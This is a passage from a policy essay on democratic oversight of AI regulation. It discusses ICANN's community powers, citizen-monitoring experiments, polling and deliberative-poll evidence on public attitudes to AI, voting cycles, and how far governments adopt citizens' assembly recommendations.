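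If ICANN's board adopts a bad budget, someone can petition one of the five groups to reject it. If that group and another back the petition, the community holds a public forum with the board. Rejection requires at least four groups to support it and no more than one to object. A temporary budget keeps ICANN running in the meantime. The same threshold applies to removing the whole board, but three groups can remove an individual director chosen by the nominating committee. The Empowered Community is a legal entity, so it can enforce these powers in court.

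In its first eight years, ICANN's community didn't reject a budget or remove a director. The threat of either may have made the board consult more carefully, or the thresholds may be too high for the powers to matter. Since either explanation is possible, ICANN's record is weak evidence that the mechanism works.

An AI monitor could give similar powers to groups representing governments, developers, independent scientists, civil society and affected communities. Under ICANN's thresholds, the other four groups could remove a failing director even if governments objected. Governments might refuse to join a security body on those terms, but they might accept a narrower power over the budget for public reporting and complaints. Limiting the power in this way would also avoid interrupting inspections. The membership rules would matter a great deal, because a developer that controlled two groups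 could block every challenge.

### When does citizen monitoring work?

All of these devices rest on the assumption that people who can complain will notice problems and get them fixed. Field experiments tested this assumption with roads in Indonesia and health clinics in Uganda.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told some randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, he sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and officials read a summary of the answers at the meetings.

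Olken needed a measure of corruption that officials couldn't fake. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and what the village claimed to have spent as missing money.

The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of the total. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings but had little average effect on missing spending. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which villagers could easily notice because the money was theirs, but not theft of materials, where each villager lost little and had less reason to confront an official. Comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, bypassing the neighbourhood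 heads who could give them to friendly villagers.

As a side effect, officials in audited villages gave more project jobs to relatives, apparently replacing one kind of favour with another that auditors were less likely to punish.

A study from Uganda seemed more encouraging. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly assigned 25 of 50 rural health clinics to community monitoring. Local organisations gave residents a report card on their clinic, then helped them agree with staff on a plan for improvement. A year later, more people were using the monitored clinics, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison areas.

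Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres, in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019). Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but the researchers found no effect on child mortality or on how many people used the centres. They also found no evidence that citizen monitoring caused the improvement in treatment.

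The larger study deserves more weight, because an unusual result is more likely with 50 clinics than with 376. The later study doesn't prove the first result was a fluke, because child mortality in Uganda had fallen considerably between the two studies, which left less room for improvement, and the programmes weren't identical. But anyone who cites the 2009 result as proof that community monitoring saves lives should also cite the later one.

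Clinics and village roads differ from AI companies in many ways, so these experiments are only a rough guide. They suggest that citizens monitor best when they can see the problem, it harms them personally, and officials can't filter what they report. A person wrongly refused a loan is harmed personally, and may be able to see the problem if the bank has to explain its decision. Unsafe training inside an AI company is more like the missing gravel, since outsiders can't see it and everyone shares the risk.

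The Indonesian result also suggests a way to combine complaints with expert audits. Villagers noticed missing wages, while engineers could measure missing gravel. An AI regulator could use public complaints to decide which systems to inspect, and also send professional auditors to frontier companies whether or not anyone had complained. If several credible complaints about the same model automatically triggered an inspection, the public would have some say in what auditors inspected, and neither the company nor the regulator could quietly ignore the complaints.

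## Does the public have preferences about AI that a regulator could follow?

People can hold an oversight body to public preferences only if they can find out what those preferences are. Sceptics doubt this is possible for a subject as technical as frontier AI. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, argued in 1964 that many people answer survey questions almost at random because they have no settled opinion. If the same is true of AI, a regulator that followed the polls would be responding to largely random answers.

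### What surveys find

American surveys from 2026 are consistent on the general direction of policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in February and March. Majorities in both parties held this view in the later survey (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans). Another 22% of adults thought the government had done about the right amount, and 8% thought it had done too much.

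Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled between 24 and 28 September held this view, while 8% said development was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

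Specific proposals are popular too. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a national February survey of 2,509 adults, 80% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation. For AI that makes important decisions about people, such as on loans or hiring, 78% wanted new programs to pass a government test and 74% wanted the government to be able to audit existing ones. An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI had 77% support. But the organisers, based at the University of Maryland, chose these policies because earlier surveys had found that both parties' voters liked them, so the results don't show that Americans agree on AI policy in general.

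Surveys provide less evidence about acceptable risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These answers show how dangerous people think AI is, but to set a threshold, a regulator would need to know how much danger they would accept, and in return for what.

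Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the people Americans most trust to regulate AI are independent experts from outside government and the AI industry. Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans had a similar result. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted, more than chose either party. Yet four in five want a federal agency. People may be imagining an agency run by independent experts, but these surveys don't establish that.

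The Annenberg surveys suggest that more people have an opinion on whether the government has done enough about AI than on which level of government should take the lead. Only 1% of respondents weren't sure about the first question. When the February survey asked about the second, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure.

They also allow a rough test of Converse's argument, because 1,241 people answered both times. If people had answered at random, their summer answers would have had almost no correlation with those from four months earlier. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby, where 1 is a perfect match. Most people therefore seem to have real opinions on these subjects, though not fixed ones. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. Annenberg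 didn't publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

### How wording changes the answer

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *New Polling*, from a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, asked voters whether they preferred regulatory "guardrails" or no regulation. Other pollsters gave people different choices:

| What respondents could choose | For more or some regulation | For less or none |
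|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation (Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute) | 81% | 6% |
| More or less regulation (Navigator Research) | 66% | 12% |
| Too little, too much or about the right amount so far (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% | 8% |

The 81% comes from states with competitive Senate races, so the polls differ in their samples as well as their questions. Still, wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone content with today's rules could say so in the Annenberg survey, but in the other poll they would have to choose guardrails because the alternative was no regulation at all. The word "guardrails" also suggests something that prevents accidents without any drawbacks.

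Survey questions can also lean against regulation. The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* asked whether it should be easier or more difficult for companies to develop AI that helps researchers cure rare diseases. Few people would choose "more difficult", but choosing "easier" wouldn't show that they oppose safety tests.

Some majorities still favour regulating AI after hearing arguments against it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against five proposals to regulate AI. They found the argument that regulation may harm innovation persuasive, but still favoured all five. In an earlier survey, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program told people that testing AI in advance would be "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". That comparison might have raised support,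 which reached 79%, but support was almost the same for the 2026 question, whose published wording doesn't mention drugs.

### What changes when people deliberate

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to learn about a subject. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them a balanced briefing, let them question experts and talk in small groups, then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

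Meta has paid for several of these, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality. The second was about how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports its results in unusual detail. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed proposals online. The control groups had 1,108 members.

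One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling her. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants' average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect of deliberating is the difference between the two changes:

**(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) ≈ −0.6**

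The equivalent figure was −1.15 in Brazil, the largest effect in the forum. The forum measured 36 ratings in each of four countries, and 30 of these 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect (11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States). Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation changed some opinions, but most ratings moved little.

Adding a condition to a proposal often mattered more than the weekend of discussion did. The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured letting chatbots use past conversations:

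| Chatbots may use past conversations | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without telling the user | 43.7 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 24.7 |
| if they tell the user | 67.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| if they tell the user, who can see and delete the history | 67.3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

After deliberating, Americans were 40 points more likely to support the practice if the chatbot told the user about it. The three versions describe different policies, so I think people were responding sensibly to those differences rather than to the wording. A regulator could use this result directly.

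Deliberation also helped some people form an opinion. Before the event, 14% of German participants didn't know whether chatbots designed to provide information should give predictable answers. Afterwards 3% didn't know, and agreement had risen from 63% to 75%. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

The results have some weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part and completed the second survey, compared with 74% of the control group, so the participants were probably more motivated. The control groups' ratings also changed for no obvious reason. The largest effect in Germany was a one-point increase, relative to the control group, in support for using sources from the user's own country, but about half of it came from a fall in the control group's rating.

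The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 points in each country. In a Norwegian deliberative poll with a control group, people became more supportive of using AI in decisions on parole, welfare and refugee placement after learning about these cases (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*). Knowledge may reduce unjustified fear. But the share of participants in Meta's forum who had used a chatbot also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so some may have become more positive because they tried the product and liked it.

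Meta's forum surveyed participants only before and after the event, so its results can't show whether the changes lasted. Better evidence comes from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll on subjects other than AI. James Fishkin, who developed the method, and his colleagues found that participants still differed from a control group in how they voted a year later. That suggests a lasting effect on political engagement, but not necessarily on opinions about a particular rule.

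A forum on AI agents followed in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, and civil society groups and academics vetted the briefing. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than infer them from location or language. Neither summary gives control-group figures or the size of the shifts in opinion, so this forum is weaker evidence than the one in 2023.

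A deliberative poll on legislation would be more useful to a regulator than the companies' forums, which were about how products should behave. Stanford ran such a poll in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, which covered automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so even 60% support among the Coloradans wouldn't reliably indicate a majority in the state. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, as Rose notes.

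### Why clear opinions may not produce a clear answer

Even if everyone had studied the subject and had a firm opinion, the public as a whole might still have no consistent preference. For example, three groups of equal size might rank three policies for frontier AI: a pause in development, compulsory licensing of developers, and voluntary reporting by companies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
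|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Pause | Licensing | Voluntary reporting |
| Group B | Licensing | Voluntary reporting | Pause |
| Group C | Voluntary reporting | Pause | Licensing |

Each ranking is reasonable. Group A fears a catastrophe and wants the strictest rule available. Group B wants the government to supervise companies, but thinks a pause would let foreign rivals take the lead. Group C believes licences would protect the largest companies from competition, so it prefers a pause to licensing.

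Now compare the policies two at a time:

- A and C prefer a pause to licensing.
- A and B prefer licensing to voluntary reporting.
- B and C prefer voluntary reporting to a pause.

Whichever policy the government chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer a different one, even though each person in the example has clear and consistent preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Three pollsters could each ask about a different pair of policies and truthfully report a two-thirds majority, and a regulator that tried to follow all three results would keep switching policies.

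In a cycle, the rules of the vote decide the outcome. If a legislature votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Legislatures often settle amendments first and vote last on whether to change the law at all. American federal oversight now relies mainly on voluntary commitments, so voluntary reporting would come last. If members voted as the three groups would, a pause would defeat licensing and then lose to voluntary reporting. The existing system would stay in place even though two-thirds of members preferred licensing to it.

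Group A could prevent this by voting in the first round for licensing instead of a pause, its favourite. Licensing would then win both rounds, and Group A would get its second choice instead of its last. But an observer who looked only at the votes would wrongly conclude that Group A preferred licensing to a pause.

Deliberation can remove a cycle without producing agreement. Suppose everyone came to place the three policies on a line from lenient to strict, and ranked them by how close they were to their favourite. Group C would still put voluntary reporting first, but would now rank licensing above a pause. Licensing would then beat each of the others by two to one. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. In a 2013 study of deliberative polls, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found that participants' preferences moved closer to being single-peaked,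 especially on subjects that had received less public attention.

But deliberation can't guarantee this result. Group C's objection to licensing is about market power, and learning more about safety wouldn't answer it. Organisers could also hide a cycle by presenting the policies only as more or less strict, so that nobody discussed competition. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that moderated discussion seems to make opinions less polarised even on divisive subjects, though this evidence comes from in-person meetings, and less polarised preferences may still form a cycle.

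The way of counting mattered in Meta's forum, which asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. No answer won a majority in any country. Before the forum, the most popular answer among American participants was "every time it responds", with 34%. After it, 19% chose this answer, while 37% wanted periodic reminders and 39% wanted a single notice when the user registers. A regulator that adopted the most popular answer would have switched from the strictest rule to nearly the most lenient.

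These options can be ordered from never to always. If people prefer options closer to their favourite, periodic reminders would have beaten every alternative in a direct vote, both before and after deliberation. After deliberation, for instance, the 56% who wanted reminders at least periodically would have outvoted the 42% who wanted one notice or none. The regulator could therefore have kept the same rule throughout. This is an inference, because the survey recorded only first choices. Asking people to rank the options would have tested it.

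### How to test whether an oversight body follows the public

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) asked people in a Colorado congressional district how often federal officials make the decision that most Americans would make. Their average guess was 32% of the time. Researchers can also compare policy with public opinion directly. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, did this for 39 policies in each American state. More popular policies were more likely to become law, but law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

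A similar test of an AI oversight body could work like this:

1. An outside organisation lists the body's rules, and the main alternatives it rejected, before seeing any survey results. Otherwise the body might test only its popular rules.
2. A survey of a representative sample asks people to rank the options for each rule. Different respondents see different wordings, and an answer counts as a preference only if it survives the change.
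3. A random part of the sample deliberates, and the rest serve as a control group. Both answer again, and then once more a year later.
4. The organisation compares each rule with majority opinion before and after deliberation, and publishes the differences.
5. The body must explain each difference within a set time.

Comparing a rule with raw and deliberated public opinion has four possible results. If the rule matches both, it needs no special defence. If it matches only deliberated opinion, the oversight body can point to what people concluded after studying the evidence, but should explain that evidence to everyone else. If it matches only raw opinion, the body has to explain why it ignored what participants learned. A rule that matches neither needs the strongest reasons, such as a constitutional right or secret evidence that an independent reviewer has checked. If majority preferences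 form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), the body should report that no rule could satisfy every majority.

The EU would match public preferences on at least one item. Its AI Act requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious. In Meta's forum, 94% of German participants wanted the chatbot to tell users this at least once before deliberating, and 96% did afterwards. The United States would show a gap on creating a new federal agency, which 80% of Americans favour. The government might reply that existing agencies can do the work, and voters could then judge that reply.

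Some of the methods a regulator would need already exist. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combined a survey of 734 residents with a panel of 40 people chosen by lot. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a process that turns points of public agreement into a draft policy, revises it with experts and the public, and ends with a vote on the text. That vote would show whether the drafters had changed what people meant.

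### What the test would miss

A perfect match with majority opinion could still be unjust. Before deliberating, 54% of Brazilian participants approved of chatbots taking their perspectives from organisations in the user's country, regardless of those organisations' human rights records or treatment of marginalised groups. Support fell to 44% afterwards, but a regulator shouldn't need to wait for opinion to shift before protecting minorities. The test should exclude basic rights or treat them as grounds for the body to overrule a majority.

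It also counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Many people who tell a pollster they want more regulation may not care much whether they get it, while a worker whose job depends on a rule cares a great deal. Surveys could ask people how important each rule is to them, or make them give up one rule to get another. But stronger preferences shouldn't simply count as extra votes, because people could exaggerate them, and the companies affected would have the strongest reason to.

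A national sample leaves out people abroad, who may use the same models and face the same risks. After deliberating, 65% of Brazilian participants but only 32% of Germans favoured chatbots using people's online activity to personalise conversations. A single product built to satisfy German regulators would match German opinion but frustrate most Brazilians. Landemore expects similar disagreements between Western countries, which emphasise privacy, and parts of Africa and India, where development is a higher priority. Companies can adapt chatbot settings to each country, but they can't do the same for the risk of a catastrophe that crosses borders. An international body would therefore need samples from many countries and a rule for weighing them.

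### What would settle the dispute over lay judgment

People who trust lay judgment think ordinary citizens reach sensible conclusions once they have time and good information. Sceptics think citizens mostly repeat what they read in the briefing. Meta's forum can't show which view is right, because participants in every country received materials from the same organisers.

An experiment could test whether the organiser of a citizen panel determines its conclusions. Researchers would randomly assign people to, say, 20 panels and ask each the same question about frontier AI. An organiser who favours strict rules would write the briefing for half of the panels, and one who favours light rules would write it for the rest. Both briefings would have to be accurate, and every panel could call its own witnesses. If support for licensing averaged 70% under one briefing and 67% under the other, sceptics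 would lose their main argument, that the organiser decides the outcome. If it averaged 80% and 40%, they would be right, and the conclusions of such panels shouldn't be treated as the public's view.

The researchers should also ask some questions whose answers they can check later, because panels could agree without understanding the facts. For example, members could predict which of two safety measures will catch more faults in a forthcoming test. The researchers should run the same experiment on groups of experts and of elected politicians, because a regulator has to choose among imperfect judges. If lay panels resisted slanted briefings as well as the experts did, predicted nearly as accurately and held the same views a year later, a regulator would have little reason to exclude them from decisions about acceptable risk. If they did clearly worse on all three, it should use public opinion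 to choose its priorities and leave specific rules to others.

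## Do public recommendations change decisions?

A citizens' panel could study the evidence, resist a slanted briefing and still change nothing, because the government can ignore its report. Uptake is the extent to which a decision-maker adopts the recommendations of a public process. It is hard to measure, because two honest researchers can study the same report and count very different numbers of adopted recommendations.

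### Why uptake is hard to measure

Some recommendations are too vague to affect decisions. In June 2026, a group of residents chosen by lot in Snohomish County, near Seattle, voted on rules for their county government's use of AI. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a company that sells to local governments, reports that just one proposal was unanimous: the county should use AI only where it is "the best solution". An official who wants to buy an AI tool presumably already thinks it is the best solution, so the county could adopt this rule without changing anything. Another proposal, which more than 95% supported, would make the county tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system. Anyone could check whether the county does this by phoning it. Requiring a high level of agreement may favour vague wording, since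 people who disagree about how much AI the county should use can all vote for it.

Partially adopted recommendations are harder to count. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. In 2021 Reporterre, a French environmental news site, judged that the government had adopted about 10% of them unchanged, altered or weakened 37%, and dropped 53%. Uptake was 10% if only full adoption counts, 47% if any adoption counts, and about 29% if altered or weakened proposals count as half. Ministers claimed a considerably higher figure. All of these counts also give a minor change to a label the same weight as a new tax.

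Other measures would have passed anyway. *Jefferson commissioners work with AI draft policy* (Peninsula Daily News, 2026) describes another Washington county's draft, which keeps a human involved in important decisions and sets standards for disclosing AI use. *Preliminary AI policy reviewed by Kitsap County Commissioners* (Kitsap Daily News, 2026) reports that staff in a third county would have to attach a statement to any work that AI had meaningfully influenced. Neither county seems to have needed an assembly to propose these rules. If Snohomish adopts similar rules, its residents may only have sped up their adoption.

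A fairer measure would compare places with and without an assembly. Suppose Snohomish adopted 60% of its assembly's proposals, and similar counties without an assembly adopted 40% of the same measures over the same period. The difference of 20 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the assembly's effect. This estimate could be too low, because the other counties might have copied Snohomish.

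Researchers also need a public record of what people asked for. In 2023 the US Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", to which technology executives had extraordinary access. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the forums. Without one, outsiders can't tell whose advice the senators took.

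### When governments ask for comments

Governments most often ask the public about AI through written consultations. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared an American consultation on open-weight models, a Colombian one on a draft national AI roadmap, and an Australian one on how to support responsible AI.

| | Comment period | Submissions | Largest group | What the government did with them |
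|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five weeks in 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) | Said it had listened, without showing how comments affected its report |
| Colombia | Nine days in 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) | Said comments had improved the roadmap, without identifying changes |
| Australia | Two months in 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of those published) | Published a response linking concerns to planned actions |

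For each consultation, Aaronson and Moreno asked how the government had publicised it, what background material it had provided, who had taken part and whether the government could show that it had used the answers. They placed each country on a scale that practitioners use, which resembles Arnstein's ladder and runs from informing the public to letting it decide. They found that all three governments had informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but rated none of the three "responsive", the next step up.

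In Colombia, the clearest case, the ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. When Aaronson and Moreno wrote to ask what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed them carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. The American consultation had a different weakness. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

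The verdict on Australia seems harsh, since its government held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, answered some submissions individually, and set up a temporary expert group on guardrails after people urged specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno mostly examined what governments wrote about the comments and didn't track whether each proposal influenced policy. Their study is therefore better evidence that governments fail to explain themselves than that the comments had no effect.

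The answer for Australia also depends on when one looks. The government proposed mandatory guardrails, dropped them and later planned a regulator, so someone tracking the submissions that had asked for specialised oversight would have recorded progress, then failure, then progress again.

Aaronson and Moreno stress that far fewer than 1% of each country's people responded. The bigger problem is that most people who answer a technical consultation already follow the subject. The low number matters less than it seems, since a citizens' assembly involves even fewer people.

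### What became of four public processes on AI

Other public bodies and universities have tried to reach a broader group. Four recent processes differ mainly in who was expected to act on the result.

| | Who ran it | Promised reply | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | Civic Genius, a nonprofit programme, with the county council's backing | Council would "formally receive" the recommendations | 35 recommendations |
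| French-speaking Switzerland | EPFL AI Center, the University of Geneva and Demoscan | No authority named | 20 proposals |
| Canada's youth assembly | Researchers and young participants | No authority named | 17 recommendations |
| Engaged California | A state agency, the Office of Data and Innovation | Agencies must use the findings "to the extent practicable" | A report due in autumn 2026 |

The **Snohomish County** council, which can pass local laws, sponsored a civic assembly on AI. It voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The council promised to receive the recommendations, according to *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page by the organiser, National Civic League. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that the council also agreed to respond to them,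 but this is weak evidence because the German campaign group wrote the article with the help of AI.

Civic Genius sent 15,000 invitations and chose 40 people. Only 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Five foundations supported the project, and members received $500 each for three weekends.

A recommendation needed 80% support, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A proposal that AI should be a tool for county employees, and shouldn't replace whole departments, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the threshold. The report included the proposal in a second list, of ideas with "broad support", but a council member who wanted to ignore it could point out that it had failed.

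The boldest of the 35 successful proposals would create a board of technical experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's AI systems. Assembly members envisioned the board classifying each system by risk and planning the audits. Creating the board would be a better test of the assembly's influence than adopting a disclosure rule, because a county is less likely to give residents a seat on such a board without being asked.

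Members presented their report on 8 July. Richmond (2026) covered the council's reaction in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Jared Mead, one of the assembly's two sponsors on the council, expected to pass many of the recommendations but probably not all. He told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. By late 2026 there was no public report that the council had adopted any of them. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a November event where both sponsors were due to speak, describes the recommendations but no resulting law. Less than five months is a short time for a county to legislate, so it would be premature to call this a failure.

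No one was obliged to consider the recommendations of the Swiss and Canadian assemblies. The EPFL AI Center offers the Swiss proposals as a guide for policymakers and civil society, but doesn't name a government that asked for them. A canton that adopted one of the proposals would not have to say where the idea came from, so uptake would be hard to trace.

The Canadian assembly was more specific. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes how 100 people aged 17 to 23 met in four cities over seven months, while thousands more took part online. Each recommendation had at least 90% support, and one was for an independent body to enforce rules on chatbots. The assembly had no bill to amend because two bills on privacy, AI and online harms had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. If a future government revives those bills, the assembly may seem to have won privacy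 protections that ministers had already proposed.

**Engaged California**, the state's online discussion platform, came with the most explicit instruction to use public input. Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026), who both work on the programme, report in *California wants to hear from you* that in May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to incorporate, as far as practicable, the findings of the platform's consultation on AI and work. Any Californian could comment, and a lottery among interested participants would then choose people for small online discussions.

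An order from the governor carries more weight with agencies than a university report. But each agency can decide what is practicable, and the quoted instruction doesn't require it to explain what it left out. The programme's record so far consists mostly of participation figures. In an earlier round on government efficiency, more than 1,450 state employees contributed over 2,500 ideas, which staff grouped into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. These figures don't measure whether the government became more efficient.

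Washington State's AI task force offers a comparison, although its members weren't chosen by lottery. The legislature required it to write three reports. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the task force made eleven recommendations, and lawmakers introduced bills on eight of them. Most bills never become law, so introducing one is only a weak form of uptake. Still, the response suggests that legislators pay more attention to advice they have asked for.

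### The longer record in Ireland, France and Spain

Assemblies on other subjects have had years to produce results, and Ireland's are the best known. In 2012, the Irish government set up a Constitutional Convention with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to answer each report in parliament within four months, though some replies took much longer. In 2013, 79% of members backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later.

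A later assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, which the constitution almost entirely prohibited. About 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the report, and in 2018 the government held a referendum in which 66% voted to remove the ban.

These results show that an assembly can anticipate what the wider public will accept, but they don't prove that the assemblies caused the change. Polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. The case for influence is stronger on abortion. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades, and the assembly showed them that ordinary people would accept more change than many of them had expected.

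Irish voters have also rejected ideas that came from assemblies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, a change the convention had narrowly supported. In March 2024 they defeated two amendments on the family and on care by large margins. Both followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's proposal on the state's duty to support carers, so the result does not show how people would have voted on the original.

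In France, President Macron didn't keep his promise to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter". He rejected three outright, including a tax on dividends, and ministers and parliament changed many others. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge how far the government had taken their proposals into account, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Macron had also agreed to a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution, but he couldn't hold it unless both houses of parliament first approved the same text. They couldn't agree on one, so the vote never took place.

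National assemblies are few and famous, so it is risky to generalise from them. In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith, Carol Galais and Pau Alarcón traced what happened to 571 proposals from more ordinary participatory processes run by Spanish local governments. A proposal was more likely to succeed if it was cheap, didn't challenge existing policy much and had support inside the municipality. Proposals also did better when they came from a well-designed process or from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of the public budget.

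The researchers couldn't assign proposals to towns at random, so some of these patterns may have other causes. They are still a reason to interpret a high rate of uptake carefully, because a panel could raise its rate by proposing only cheap measures that officials already wanted. In AI, a proposal to put a notice on a chatbot would probably score well, while a proposal to limit the size of training runs would score badly even if it mattered far more.

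### Which arrangements help?

An assembly can at least give officials an estimate of what its proposals would cost, even though it shouldn't aim to make them cheap. It can also win support inside the government without weakening the proposals. In Snohomish, however, the county executive kept staff out of the assembly to protect its independence, although Nate Nehring, the other sponsoring council member, had suggested sending people from the IT department. The employees who run the county's AI tools therefore had no chance to warn members which ideas wouldn't work, or to become advocates for the ones that would. Staff could have given evidence in one session and then left.

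A powerful sponsor helps only with decisions it controls. The Snohomish council can pass an ordinance on chatbots, but it can't change how a company trains the model behind them. A national assembly on frontier AI would need the backing of a legislature or regulator. If the assembly reported to several bodies, each would need to say in advance which proposals it would answer.

A duty to respond is the simplest arrangement to add. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, complains that people who attend ordinary public meetings get "no feedback" on whether they had any impact. Since 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium has had a stricter system, in which a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot sets topics for assemblies. The parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations, say whether it will act on them, give reasons for any it rejects and later report on progress.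 A government with this duty could still reject every proposal, but it would have to answer each one separately. It could not just reply, as Colombia did, that the comments had improved the document in general.

Linking the process to a public vote goes further, because voters can make a decision themselves instead of hoping that officials will follow their advice. In November 2026, voters favoured tighter limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Roark's opinion piece *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules about approval and zoning.

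A vote can also stop an assembly's proposal. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system, and the provincial government put it to a referendum the next year. Almost 58% voted for it, but the government required 60%. For AI, referendums are better suited to deciding whether to allow a data centre nearby than to setting a risk threshold for a new model, which may need revising every few months.

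### Should recommendations be binding?

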